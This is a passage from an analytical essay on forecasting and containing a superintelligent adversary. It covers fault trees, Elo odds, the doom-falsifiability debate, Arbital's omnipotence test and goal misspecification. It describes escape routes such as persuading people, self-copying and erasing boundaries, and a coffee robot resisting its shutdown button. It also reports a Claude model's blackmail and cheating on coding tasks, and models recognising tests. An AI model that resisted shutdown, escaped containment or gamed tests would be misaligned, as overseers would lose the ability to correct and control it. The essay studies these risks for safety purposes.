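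Szabo, whose argument with Wei Dai about cryptography appeared earlier, was concerned with movements rather than muggers. The LessWrong discussion *Nick Szabo: Beware Pascal's Scams* quotes his definition of a *Pascal's scam* as a belief system that asks people to hope for or worry about very improbable outcomes with very large consequences. A lottery has known odds, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning $1 billion is worth nearly $1 million of effort. In real life, however, a low estimate usually reflects poor evidence. Szabo also denied that sceptics must either refute a half-plausible story of catastrophe or pay for protection.

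Someone in the discussion replied that this misrepresented the Singularity Institute, as Yudkowsky's organisation was then called, because its staff had explicitly rejected Pascalian arguments and said that the risks were quite probable. The Substack essay *Not Every Inconvenient Conclusion Is A Pascal's Wager* makes a similar complaint about the label. It says that nobody calls it a wager to worry that the war in Ukraine might turn nuclear, and that people should be wary of dismissing any risk above about 1 in 10,000 as a Pascal's wager.

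This is a good answer to the charge that the danger is too improbable to consider, but it doesn't show whether a particular measure would reduce the danger. One of the institute's critics thought donations would make hardly any difference even if the risk was real. A defender replied that we know enough physics to rule out perpetual motion machines, but know nothing comparable that rules out progress on Friendly AI. Another commenter suggested comparing the odds of a hostile AI if the institute had little money with the odds if it had a lot.

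Comparing a grant's cost with the expected loss it prevents is the right approach, but it is very hard to do. If the loss would be $10 trillion and a $1 million grant lowers its probability by one in a million, the grant saves an expected $10 million. If it lowers the probability by one in a billion, it saves only $10,000. Nobody can measure the difference between these two effects, and the size of the loss magnifies any mistake.

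The errors also tend to inflate the estimate for whichever measure looks best. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes this effect, the *optimizer's curse*. Suppose ten measures are each worth $1 million, and an analyst's estimate of each is off by $1 million, equally likely to be too high or too low. The measure that looks best will almost certainly appear to be worth $2 million. Estimates of more speculative measures can be further off, so choosing the highest estimate favours those measures even when they are no better. An analyst can correct for this by trusting estimates less when they rest on weak evidence.

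### A fault tree for superintelligence

Some researchers have applied standard risk methods to superintelligence anyway. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) uses a *fault tree*, a diagram that starts with a disaster and works down to the events that could cause it. Engineers use fault trees for nuclear power stations, and Schneier's attack trees are similar.

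The scenario begins with a *seed AI*, a system that can improve its own software or hardware. It builds better and better successors until one of them is superintelligent and has a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning that it could take over the world. Catastrophe requires six conditions, in two groups of three. The first three give the machine its advantage:

- It must be possible for a self-improving machine to become superintelligent.
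- Someone must build the seed AI.
- Attempts to contain it must fail.

The other three make it use that advantage to cause a catastrophe:

- Human attempts to give it safe goals must fail.
- It must not develop safe goals of its own accord.
- Nothing must deter it from acting on unsafe goals.

Preventing any one of the six prevents the catastrophe. Barrett and Baum attach five kinds of intervention to the lower branches. Review boards could stop risky projects or insist on containment. Safety research could make the machine's goals more likely to be safe. Enhanced humans might keep up with a machine that improves slowly, but not with one that improves too fast for people to intervene. Confinement could restrict what the machine can do, such as by allowing it only to answer questions. Other AIs could prevent the machine from gaining the advantage.

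Barrett and Baum mark conditions only as true or false, because they thought it would take a great deal more research to estimate probabilities properly. Invented figures show how the tree would work with them. Suppose the chance that such a machine is possible is 0.8, and the chance that someone builds it if so is 0.5. Containment always fails and deterrence never works, so those two conditions have probability 1. Human attempts at safe goals fail half the time, and the machine has a 0.8 chance of not finding safe goals by itself. The chance of catastrophe is

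0.8 × 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.16.

If nothing can contain the machine, better confinement leaves the risk at 16%. Halving either the chance that someone builds it or the chance that human attempts to give it safe goals fail lowers the risk to 8%. Each probability has to assume that the conditions before it are met. For example, a company racing a competitor might be more likely both to build the machine and to neglect the machine's goals, so an analyst who multiplied separate averages would make the same mistake as with the warehouse.

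The tree also shows that one measure can reduce one risk while increasing another. Barrett and Baum note that building a seed AI earlier might make it improve more slowly and so be easier to contain, but would leave less time to design safe goals. A review board that merely delayed a project might therefore allow more time to design safe goals but make the AI harder to contain. Review boards may also miss secret projects or have no authority over work in another country.

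The tree includes some assumptions about the machine's strength. Barrett and Baum assume that people can no longer fix its goals once it is superintelligent, because their efforts would presumably have no effect on it. They also cite Bostrom's argument that a machine with a decisive advantage could not be deterred. They leave open the possibility that containment could work, but warn that even the best containment may fail. Someone who disagrees with any of these points can change that part of the tree and see how the answer changes.

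The biggest uncertainty is how the safety measures combine. Barrett and Baum list four kinds that designers might build into a seed AI: safe goals, goals that stay the same as it improves, openness to further training, and anything else that might help. They don't know whether one of these would be enough or whether all four are necessary. Suppose each fails independently 30% of the time. If any one is enough, the overall chance of failure is 0.3^4, or less than 1%. If all four are necessary, it is 1 − 0.7^4, or about 76%. Finding out which case is true would matter much more than estimating the 30% more precisely.

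### Pathways that start from what a model can do

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, covers a wider range of dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber attacks; sudden loss of control; gradual loss of control; environmental damage; and geopolitical conflict. Chin objects that people usually describe catastrophic AI risks vaguely, without setting out the steps that lead from today's systems to the harm.

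Each pathway has a hazard, an event and a consequence. For biological weapons, the hazard is a model with the relevant knowledge, the event is the release of a biological agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. The same knowledge can help medical researchers, so the hazard does not always lead to harm. A defender can intervene at any step between the hazard and the consequence.

Chin prefers "risk modeling" to "threat modeling" because some of these dangers have no attacker. For those that do, the suggested measures include checking who the customers are, detecting malicious use and protecting the model from theft. These measures apply to a model that already exists, and they are useful only if the people misusing it can be stopped. Developers could also act earlier, for example by building AI systems that do not act as independent agents, which would change what kind of adversary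 could exist.

Chin notes that risk modelling for AI puts less emphasis on numbers than in other fields, and these pathways are flowcharts without probabilities. They can help a developer find a place to intervene, but not decide whether money would do more good there or elsewhere. Analysts estimating the probability of a biological attack could at least start from what they know about human attackers and laboratories, but with a superintelligence they would have to estimate how often containment fails against a machine that nobody has observed.

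## Predicting an opponent more intelligent than the modeller

A fault tree or a list of attack routes contains only what its author thought of, and a more intelligent opponent is more likely to find what the author missed. The accountant might list the door, the cabinet and the cleaner, then lose the file in a way he hadn't imagined. He can still predict that he will lose the file without knowing how it will happen.

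### Moves and outcomes

Yudkowsky explains the difference in *Belief in Intelligence* (Read the Sequences). He is too weak a chess player to predict the next move of Garry Kasparov, the former world champion. If he tried, he would pick the best move he could see, which is also what he would pick for an ordinary grandmaster in the same position. So when he says that Kasparov is the better player, he is predicting that Kasparov will probably win, not which moves he will make. A loss would count against that prediction.

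Chess players put numbers on such predictions with Elo ratings. A win is worth one point and a draw half a point. A player rated *D* points below the opponent can expect to score, per game,

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400)).

Under the Elo formula, a player rated 400 points below an opponent is expected to score 1/11 of the available game points, or about 9%. At 800 rating points below, the expected score is 1/101, or about 1%, which is roughly one win or two draws in 100 games. The formula works without any information about openings or tactics because ratings come from the results of earlier games.

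*When do brains beat brawn in chess* describes an experiment by an amateur rated about 1100. The amateur's estimated chance of beating Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, was 1 in 1.3 million, which corresponds to a rating gap of about 2,450 points. The amateur thought the real chance was probably lower, about the same as the chance of stumbling on a bug in the program. The rating formula is an extrapolation for a gap this large, because nobody plays a million games to check it.

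Yudkowsky's other example is a friend who drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can predict where they will end up even though he can't predict a single turn, but he has to know that the friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get there and knows the city. In a threat model, these would be the adversary's goal, capability and access. An analyst who knows all three can sometimes predict the result without listing the routes.

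A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence* objected that intelligence isn't the only case where we can predict an outcome without predicting the steps. Nobody can predict one toss of a fair coin, but the share of heads over many tosses will be close to half. However, an intelligent agent adjusts when someone interferes. A driver takes another road if one is closed, whereas a coin that has landed heads ten times in a row is no more likely to land tails next. A defender who blocks one route should therefore expect an intelligent adversary to look for another.

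Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* describes a thought experiment about Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Kasparov. Suppose you write down how likely you think each of Deep Blue's possible moves is, and a second program, RandomBlue, picks its move at random using your probabilities. Your predictions for the two programs are identical on any given turn, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a strange move, it has probably found something you missed, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. Likewise, if the accountant's former partner suddenly loses interest in the office door, the accountant should suspect that the partner has found another way in.

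A weaker player can predict defeat without knowing how to avoid it. A chess player rated 800 points below an opponent gains little by choosing an opening carefully, and changing the game can help much more.

### Games that skill cannot win

According to Arbital, people may already know the best way to play a simple, closed game, in which case nobody can play it better than they do. Checkers is far from simple, with about 5 × 10^20 possible positions, but a team led by the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer announced in 2007 that it had solved the game. The result is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. A defender who always plays correctly will therefore never lose, even to an opponent with unlimited intelligence.

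The Elo formula gives a sufficiently superior player almost all the points, but in checkers no opponent can expect more than half the points against perfect defence. Similarly, the lying prover in the graph protocol had a ½ chance of surviving a round whatever it did.

A perfect defence requires a correct reply to every legal move and an opponent who makes only legal moves. The one-time pad meets similar conditions for keeping a message secret, provided nobody steals the key. An office has no complete list of legal moves, so the accountant can't work out a perfect defence this way.

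A weaker player can also win if the stronger one gives up enough material. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program, has versions that play "odds games", in which it starts without some of its pieces. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, has played matches against it at three different handicaps. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* gives the scores, and The Spectator's *Man and machine* confirms the first.

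| Piece Leela plays without | Speed | Leela's result | Leela's share of points | Elo advantage this implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Blitz | Won 14–2 | 87.5% | About 340 |
| Rook | Blitz | Won 9.5–4.5 | 68% | About 130 |
| Queen | Bullet | Drawn | 50% | 0 |

These matches are not a controlled experiment, because bullet games are even faster than blitz games and Leela's hardware was upgraded before the rook match. But an extra piece clearly helps against an opponent that is far better at chess, even if it helps less than people expect. Nakamura, for example, was surprised to lose the match at rook odds.

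Leela can win at odds even when its opponent has more time to think than in fast games. Playing without a knight, it won 14 games, drew two and lost two against Grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, with 15 minutes a side and ten seconds added per move, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024). Time does matter, though. When Leela played without its queen against opponents without a knight, it scored over 86% in the first 300 blitz games, mostly against international masters, the rank below grandmaster. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela odds challenges on Lichess* (2026) explains that the organiser then allowed longer games to give the humans a better chance.

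The developers have tried to work out how large a difference in skill extra material can offset. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) put one point of material at roughly 70 Elo, so a queen, at nine points, would make up for a gap of 630. After a tournament at slower speeds in November 2025, Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) estimated that a missing rook handicaps Leela about four times as much as a missing pawn, and a missing knight about three times as much. Chess books usually value a rook at five pawns, but that value is for the endgame. Nobody could have worked out the right figure for the start of the game without playing many odds games.

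The amateur who had almost no chance in an ordinary game eventually beat Stockfish with a material advantage. *When do brains beat brawn in chess* reports that it took about 20 games to get a draw and another 30 to get a win. A defender who could survive only one loss would not get that many attempts. Leela is a tougher opponent than Stockfish in these conditions because its developers trained special networks to play with missing pieces. Similarly, a restriction that stops today's AI system may be much less effective against one that has practised working under it.

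Real adversaries can often obtain what they lack. Leela cannot restore its missing queen before the game, but a machine with no money could earn some, and one with no access to a building could persuade somebody to let it in. A handicap is therefore most useful when the defender can keep it in place. Chess players also have exactly opposed goals, while a machine's goals might conflict with ours only partly or not at all.

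### Yampolskiy's proof

The novelist Vernor Vinge found that he couldn't write a story about a human with vastly amplified intelligence. Arbital's explanation, which it calls Vinge's Principle, is that if you could predict every move Deep Blue would make, you could play chess as well as Deep Blue by making those moves yourself.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has turned this idea into a proof by contradiction:

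1. Suppose that a person could accurately predict all of a superintelligence's decisions.
2. The person could then make the same decisions.
3. The person would then be as intelligent as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is, by definition, more intelligent than any person, so the supposition must be false.

Step 2 is weaker than it looks. Someone who needed ten years to predict each of the machine's decisions could not act on the predictions in time, and someone who predicted them by running a copy of the machine would be relying on the copy's intelligence, not their own.

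Even if every step is sound, the proof shows only that nobody can predict *all* the decisions. A person might still predict 99 out of 100, or any decision where the best choice is obvious. This is a real limitation, because the one they miss could be the decision that matters, as it often is in chess. But police can't predict everything a burglar will do either, and they can still say which houses he is likely to avoid. Yampolskiy accepts that unpredictability in his sense doesn't rule out statistical forecasts that are better than chance.

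Some predictions don't depend on the adversary's decisions at all. The former partner who intercepts a message encrypted with a one-time pad may have thoughts that no human could follow, but he will still put the chance of a settlement at 70%. The accountant can predict this because he knows what information the partner lacks. (Chaos, as on the pinball table, sets a separate limit on what the partner himself can predict.)

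*On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) goes further and argues that people cannot fully control advanced AI. Yampolskiy concentrates on what he considers the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because anyone who could control that could also control simpler systems. This is true, but people might still be able to control simpler systems even if controlling the superintelligence proved impossible. Yampolskiy agrees that some control may be possible in certain situations and that the best we can hope for is "Safer AI".

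He then argues that where humanity's survival is concerned, "there is no such thing as partial safety". This is hard to accept if "safer" means a smaller chance of catastrophe. In the invented fault tree, halving the chance that someone builds the machine lowered the risk from 16% to 8%. An 8% risk is not safe, but a defender has good reason to prefer it to 16%.

### Too complex to model

Perhaps the real problem is that nobody can calculate such figures for a sufficiently powerful machine. *Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) examines this possibility. It assumes an AI capable of "arbitrarily powerful optimisation" rather than forecasting what AI will be able to do, and takes no position on whether such optimisation is realistic.

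Their subject is an extreme version of Goodhart's Law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In the extreme version, almost any goal would lead to human extinction if an AI pursued it far enough. The argument has four parts:

- **A1.** Any attempt to specify human values will be imperfect, because concepts such as "happiness" and "being alive" are hard to define in terms of physics.
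- **A2.** A machine with an imperfect goal has a reason to disrupt its surroundings, because it can take almost anything apart for resources.
- **A3.** Enough disruption would kill everyone, since people depend on their surroundings to live. People might also object, which would give the machine a reason to remove them first.
- **A4.** Restrictions will by default fail against a sufficiently powerful machine, because the world offers so many ways around them.

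They illustrate A4 with a robot told to stay inside a chalk circle. It could persuade someone outside to carry out its instructions, copy its program to a nearby computer, or rub out the chalk. It might also find a method nobody had thought of, such as a sequence of words that reliably makes people obey.

Kovarik and colleagues ask what a model would need to include for anyone to check the argument, without claiming that the argument is correct. They illustrate the method with an example in which Alice points her rocket at the Moon, and Bob says it will miss because the Moon will have moved by the time the rocket arrives. A model that gets most of the physics wrong could still be useful for checking Bob's argument, but only if the Moon moves in the model.

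They apply the same test to the argument about AI.

| Part of the argument | What the model must allow | A model that fails |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Human concepts that are not basic building blocks of the model | One where the AI's two actions are labelled "help" and "harm" |
| A2 | Changing or dismantling almost anything | A virtual conference venue with fixed scenery |
| A3 | An outcome that represents human extinction | A boat-racing game where the worst outcome is a crash |
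| A4 | At least one of: other agents that respond flexibly, an AI that can copy itself, restrictions that exist inside the model, or effects unknown to the designer | A model of the Earth built inside the computer game *Minecraft* |

The designer must also have tried to make the model reasonably accurate. Finally, for a rigorous proof, a team of outstanding experts must be able to find a nearly optimal strategy for each goal the AI might have and show that it is nearly optimal. They can do this for some versions of poker, but not for the real world.

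Every feature needed to represent the argument makes the model harder to solve. A model in which a machine can dismantle anything, copy itself and negotiate with people has too many possible strategies for anyone to analyse. Researchers could experiment instead, but the relevant experiment might require building the dangerous machine. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that extinction from AI might be "invisible" to current scientific methods, whether or not the risk is real.

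This is a more careful version of the ranking argument. The defences may score differently, but nobody can work out the scores.

Kovarik and colleagues present this as a possibility and do not prove that every model meeting the first conditions is unsolvable. They also suggest splitting the question into smaller parts that simpler models could handle. For example, a model can show whether a machine can get around a particular restriction without including extinction.

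A defender may also not need to know the opponent's nearly optimal strategy. The proof for the graph protocol puts an upper bound on every liar's chance of success without identifying a best way to lie. If engineers could prove a similar bound on the harm a machine could do under some restriction, they could use it without knowing what the machine would do. A4 is a reason to doubt that such bounds will be easy to find, especially for restrictions that people have to enforce, but it doesn't rule them out.

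### The charge of unfalsifiability

People who can't solve a model or run the experiment have to rely on less formal arguments. The best-known recent example is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. They argue that if developers build a superintelligence with anything like current methods, it will have goals very different from ours and will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them.

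The founders of the AI company Mechanize, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), replied in November of that year with *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They want the theory to make testable predictions about weaker systems, though they agree that it would be unreasonable to ask for an example of a hostile superintelligence. If the theory applies only to future superintelligences, they write, it is "functionally unfalsifiable".

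Yudkowsky and Soares say that a chatbot's friendliness is poor evidence of its goals, because its developers trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer that any behaviour could be dismissed this way. A colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office might be generous or might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should take the poisoning theory seriously without specific evidence. They compare Yudkowsky and Soares's method to theology, because it relies on long chains of abstract reasoning about very powerful beings that do not exist.

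The book's online appendix does offer evidence, including cases of a Claude model resorting to blackmail, another cheating on coding tasks, and chatbots driving users into delusions. Barnett and colleagues reply that these behaviours are rare and recognisably human, so they don't show that AI systems have alien goals.

In *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a passage-by-passage response on LessWrong, S.K. disputes this with a stranger example, GPT-4o's obsession with spirals. He adds that human drives would not be much comfort, since people who have them have committed genocide. A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* similarly thought that a single superintelligent human would be dangerous. These are good arguments for danger, because a machine's goals can differ from those of the people around it without being alien. But the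 claim about alien goals is central to the book, so replacing it with a claim about human goals changes the theory that critics were asked to test.

The two sides also disagree about whether training gives developers enough control. Yudkowsky and Soares compare it to evolution, which selected people for having children but produced people who like ice cream. Barnett and colleagues say that evolution could change only the genome, whereas gradient descent, the usual method of training AI, adjusts every number in the network. One of the forum commenters replied that developers do not choose those numbers individually. They choose a fairly simple scoring rule and a method for updating the network, and both could fit into DNA. The commenter has identified a real gap in the argument, because fine adjustment gives developers control over behaviour that they score but less assurance about situations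 that never came up in training.

The most important disagreement is about the chance to correct mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that engineers can test their ideas only on machines too weak to kill everyone, and that the ideas then have to work on the first machine strong enough to do so. Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect such a sharp divide. They point out that Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to switch off easily but not powerful enough to take over the world, and say that AI systems will pass through a similar stage. They argue that models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because developers released them, noticed problems and fixed them.

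S.K. replies that a model with no chance of taking over has no reason to try, so its good behaviour reveals little about what it would do with a real chance. It may also recognise when people are testing it. He cites the *AI 2027* scenario, in which a company improves its models one generation at a time and misses the problem in an intermediate model because nobody can read its reasoning. The scenario is fictional, so it can't show that this will happen, but it does illustrate that iteration requires developers to notice a failure and survive it, and that gradual progress doesn't guarantee they will do either.

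### Untestable and empty claims

*Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, agrees that pessimists can explain away any well-behaved model as too weak, too different from a superintelligence or secretly deceptive, but adds that they might still be right. It attributes much of the dispute to different starting points. Optimists note that people have made earlier technologies safe by trial and error, so they want pessimists to prove that AI is different. Pessimists think it is obviously dangerous to build something more powerful than all of humanity, and they expect optimists to show that it is safe.

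Falsifiability is a crude test of whether a threat model is meaningful. In *Why Falsifiability does not Demarcate Science from Pseudoscience*, the philosopher John Norton criticises the hope that one simple test can replace the complicated work of weighing evidence. Some claims are untestable only for a time. Copernicus's theory that the Earth goes round the Sun, published in 1543, implied that nearby stars should appear to shift slightly over the year. Astronomers could not measure the shift until the 1830s, because the stars were much further away than people had assumed. His claim was meaningful before then because it ruled out a sky in which no star ever shifted, however carefully anyone looked.

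A claim is empty only if its supporters could reconcile it with every possible future. The central claim of Yudkowsky and Soares has content in this sense too, because it rules out a future in which people build a superintelligence with current methods and live happily alongside it. If people built one this way and the claim proved correct, nobody would survive to record the result.

A theory can predict a lot about the future but little about what we should observe today. Suppose someone gives the pessimists' theory a 50% chance of being right, and a researcher then tests a current model. If the model has a 60% chance of misbehaving under the pessimists' theory and a 30% chance under the optimists', misbehaviour should raise that 50% to 67%, and good behaviour should lower it to 36%. If both theories give the same chance of misbehaviour, neither result should change the estimate.

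Pessimists who treat blackmail by a chatbot as support for their theory must also treat good behaviour as evidence against it, though the two need not count equally. If they say weak models would behave well under either theory, they can't use good behaviour against the optimists, but the optimists can't claim it as strong support either. In that case, anyone who is highly confident in either theory needs some other reason for that confidence.

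It also matters whether the other side would have made the same prediction. Another commenter on the forum argued that Yudkowsky deserves no special credit for expecting AI systems to exploit badly designed goals, because researchers had seen this before he wrote about it. In a 1998 paper, a simulated cyclist learned to ride in circles because it earned rewards for riding towards a target but lost nothing for riding away.

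The main weakness of the chess comparison is that a superintelligence has no record of past games like the one anyone betting on Kasparov can look up. The prediction that it would beat us is as meaningful as the prediction that Kasparov would win, but it has much less evidence behind it.

Researchers could reduce the disagreement by testing predictions on which the two sides differ. Optimists should expect a training method that makes one generation of models behave well to keep working on the next, with some repairs. Pessimists should expect it to fail more often as models get more chances to act unobserved and get better at recognising tests. If the repaired method kept working as those chances grew, the pessimists' case would be weaker, though not refuted for a machine that could win.

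## Friendly AI: removing the adversary instead of resisting it

The accountant buys locks because he has no influence over what his former partner wants. People who build an AI system have some influence over its goals, because those goals come from their work. They could try to build a machine that would leave the tax file alone even if every door were open. This is the idea behind Friendly AI, and it makes the assumption of unlimited power useful for designing the machine, though not for choosing locks.

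### Assuming omnipotence to test a design

Yudkowsky's version of the idea appears in *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, a page on Arbital, a website he helped create. In the test, designers imagine that their AI suddenly knows every fact and can bring about any outcome directly. If the result would be a disaster, the design has a bug, even if the AI is far too weak to cause one today. The design passes if the AI would still behave well or would fail safely, for example by pausing to ask its users what to do.

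The test doesn't require anyone to believe that such a machine could exist. Arbital compares it to finding a fault in rocket software. Suppose NASA engineers discovered that an alignment of four planets would crash their program and blow up the engines. They would fix the program even if no such alignment was due for a century, because the crash would show that it handled some general case wrongly.

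Assuming omnipotence can help designers choose between designs for a machine, though not between barriers against it. A machine that can pick any outcome *o* picks the one that scores highest on its own goal, *u*(*o*). The designers can change that choice by changing *u*, but not by adding locks. The machine that might burn the tax file to keep outsiders from reading it would have no reason to do so if its goal also required the accountant to have a readable copy.

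The test also exposes assumptions that designers didn't know they were making. Suppose programmers plan to watch a machine for unexpected gains in ability and press a pause button if they see one. Their plan works only if they can react faster than the machine improves. Arbital's alternative is for the machine itself to detect any unapproved new ability and stop until somebody approves it. Similarly, a list of forbidden plans fails when the machine finds a harmful plan that isn't on the list. A short list of permitted plans is safer, because the machine can't use a new option until its users add it.

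Arbital recommends ordinary security as a fallback. Designers first assume that every barrier will fail and try to make the machine harmless anyway. Then they assume that their design is flawed and add barriers that could stop a machine with only realistic power, such as a metal cage that blocks radio signals. Only the first step assumes an omnipotent machine, so designers can still use a limited adversary to decide which barriers to build.

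### Designing out the conflict

The test is a special case of Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle*, under which designers should build an advanced AI so that it and its operators never come into conflict. Nuclear power stations have a concrete shell in case the core melts, but nobody plans a meltdown on the assumption that the shell will contain it. Similarly, engineers may keep an AI off the internet, but they should first try to build one that would do nothing harmful there.

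The argument for this rule is that if a machine is looking for a way onto the internet, and the engineers are relying on it not to find one, they have to think of every method before it does. It might produce mobile phone signals by carefully timing its use of memory, or talk an operator into connecting it. If the machine never starts looking, the engineers don't have to anticipate every method.

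Unfortunately, a machine can start looking for ways around its operators while pursuing an innocent goal. A robot that has to fetch coffee can't do so if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to interfere with its shutdown button. Arbital describes what happens when designers try to patch the robot's goal:

- If they make it want a shutdown button to exist, it will still want nobody to press the button.
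- If they make it want people to press the button whenever they wish to, it will try to keep them from wishing to.
- If they make it want to shut down after somebody presses the button, it may first build another machine to fetch the coffee.

Designers could instead try to stop the robot from thinking about the button, but a machine that is good at explaining what it observes will tend to work out that the button exists. Arbital calls implementing the principle "a major open problem". Wei Dai's claim that full security requires solving Friendliness is more convincing for a shutdown button than for a cipher, because the button protects the operators' freedom to change their minds.

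### Too weak, or strong in the wrong place

A machine that would be safe if it were omnipotent could still be dangerous at a lower level of ability. Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), discusses this possibility in *Robustness to Scale* (2018), which is about how a design would behave if its abilities changed. A design is robust to scaling up if its safety doesn't depend on the machine being weak. Garrabrant suggests checking this by imagining that the machine actually maximised whatever it is trying to increase, which is much like the omnipotence test.

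A design is robust to scaling down if it fails gracefully when the machine is less capable than its designers assumed. Garrabrant's example is a machine that predicts people's judgements and acts only in ways it predicts they would approve of. If its predictions are perfect, it does nothing they would object to. But if a plan depends on 100 independent predictions, each with a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 0.99^100, or about 37%. A commenter compares such a machine to a guard dog that bites a police officer because it doesn't understand the uniform. Dog owners manage this problem with training and leashes.

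Differences in ability between the parts of an AI can also cause trouble. Suppose one part suggests plans and another checks them for flaws. If the first becomes much better than the second, it may find plans that exploit the checker's weaknesses. A commenter on Arbital's page thought it was ambitious to demand safety even if one part became omniscient and the others didn't, and doubted that a large gap would open unnoticed. The reply was that a good design should detect the gap and stop. This precaution seems sensible if it takes little effort to add, even for someone who thinks the gap is unlikely.

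Garrabrant concedes that robustness to scale is very difficult, and that people may have to depend on systems without much of it and be careful not to push them too far. He asks only that they realise they are relying on such systems.

### A goal that leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) uses a mathematical model to show why a reasonable-looking goal can fail the omnipotence test. The paper begins with King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and starved because he had forgotten about food. In the model, a person cares about several features of the world, but a robot's goal includes only some of them. The robot can't increase every feature at once because resources are limited.

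Suppose the accountant lets a machine divide 100 hours of staff time between guarding files (*a*) and preparing tax returns (*b*). The value of the work to him is √*a* + √*b*, so each extra hour on a task is worth less than the one before. But he has told the machine to increase only *a*.

| Hours guarding files (*a*) | Hours on tax returns (*b*) | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 14.14 |
| 60 | 40 | 14.07 |
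| 80 | 20 | 13.42 |
| 99 | 1 | 10.95 |
| 100 | 0 | 10 |

If the machine starts from an even split and is allowed to move only ten hours, the accountant loses about 0.5% of the value and may never notice. If it can move all 50, he loses 29%. Each hour moved does more damage than the one before. The first ten together reduce the value by 0.07, while the last hour alone reduces it by 0.95. The machine has the same goal in both cases and no ill will towards anyone, so it does more harm only because it can move more hours.

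This is why the omnipotence test is useful. If the accountant asks what the machine would do without any restriction, he can see at once that nobody would prepare the tax returns. If he only watched it at 60/40, he could conclude, even after years, that its goal was good enough.

The harm in this example has a limit, because *b* can't fall below zero and the value can't fall below 10. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a robot with an incomplete goal will eventually make things arbitrarily bad if two conditions hold. Roughly, the first is that any sufficiently large change to the world, in any direction, is either impossible or undesirable, and the second is that at least one feature missing from the robot's goal can fall far enough. An incomplete goal alone doesn't guarantee a catastrophe. The size of the loss depends on how badly the accountant needs what he forgot to mention. If his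 true value were *a* × *b*, because neither task was any use without the other, he would have 2,500 at an even split, 2,400 at 60/40 and nothing at 100/0.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also study ways to prevent the loss, such as forbidding the robot to change anything its goal doesn't mention. If the staff spent 40 hours on each task and had 20 hours idle, a robot that left *b* alone could use the idle time to raise *a* to 60, and the total value would rise from 12.65 to 14.07. But designers would have to stop the robot from affecting many things they hadn't listed.

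The other way is to keep updating the goal. Suppose the office starts with 20 hours on files and 80 on returns. Moving an hour from returns to files adds about 0.11 to the value and takes away about 0.06, so telling the machine to increase *a* helps at first. The accountant should stop it at 50/50. The general proof assumes that the machine doesn't waste resources, that it changes the world slowly compared with how fast people react, and that it doesn't interfere with their attempts to give it a new goal. A machine that went from 20/80 to 100/0 before the accountant looked would lower the value from 13.4 to 10. An omnipotent machine could violate the last two assumptions, so designers would have to design its goals so that it waits for corrections.

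*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about fixed goals defined only by outcomes. It compares two robots. An untrained neural network controls the first, which falls over and lies there. The second is superintelligent and pursues whatever outcomes an untrained network scores highly. It would try to rearrange the world to get a high score, and the result might look nothing like the world we know. This robot is dangerous because it is extremely competent at pursuing a meaningless goal, whereas the first is too incompetent to do harm.

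Designers would normally give a machine much better information than that. But if they describe their preferences in a message of *k* bits, the machine's goal can contain at most *k* bits of information about them. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a goal would need an impractically large amount of information to be safe for a sufficiently capable machine. They conclude that anyone using a fixed goal of this type must limit the machine's capability, and that the right limit produces valuable results. In the office that starts at 20/80, a machine that can move 30 hours raises the value to its maximum of 14.14, but one that can move 80 hours does harm.

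The theorem depends on those conditions, and it does not cover every kind of goal. Designers can also judge a machine's actions directly, for example by training it to imitate people. The drawback, as Marklund and colleagues point out, is that people cannot demonstrate a cure for cancer that no one has found, though they could reward a machine for finding one.

### Machines that have to trust their successors

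Even if designers found the right goal, a very capable AI might rewrite its own program or build a better AI, and the new version would need to keep that goal. From 2013, MIRI worked on this problem as part of a programme called agent foundations. Researchers used the name "tiling agent" for a machine that builds similar or slightly better versions of itself, which build further versions in turn. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* explains that the name comes from the way this pattern repeats, like tiles on a floor.

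Yudkowsky and his colleague Marcello Herreshoff studied machines that act only when they can prove that an action meets some standard, such as being safe. A machine A that follows this rule might consider building a machine B that follows the same rule with the same axioms but works much faster. B will do only what it has proved to be safe, so to approve B, A needs to prove that whatever B proves is true.

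This looks like an easy step, because A and B use the same axioms, but a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 prevents it. *P* can be any statement, such as "this action is safe". As *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) explains, the theorem covers logical systems at least as powerful as the standard axioms of arithmetic:

If a system proves "if *P* is provable, then *P*", it proves *P*.

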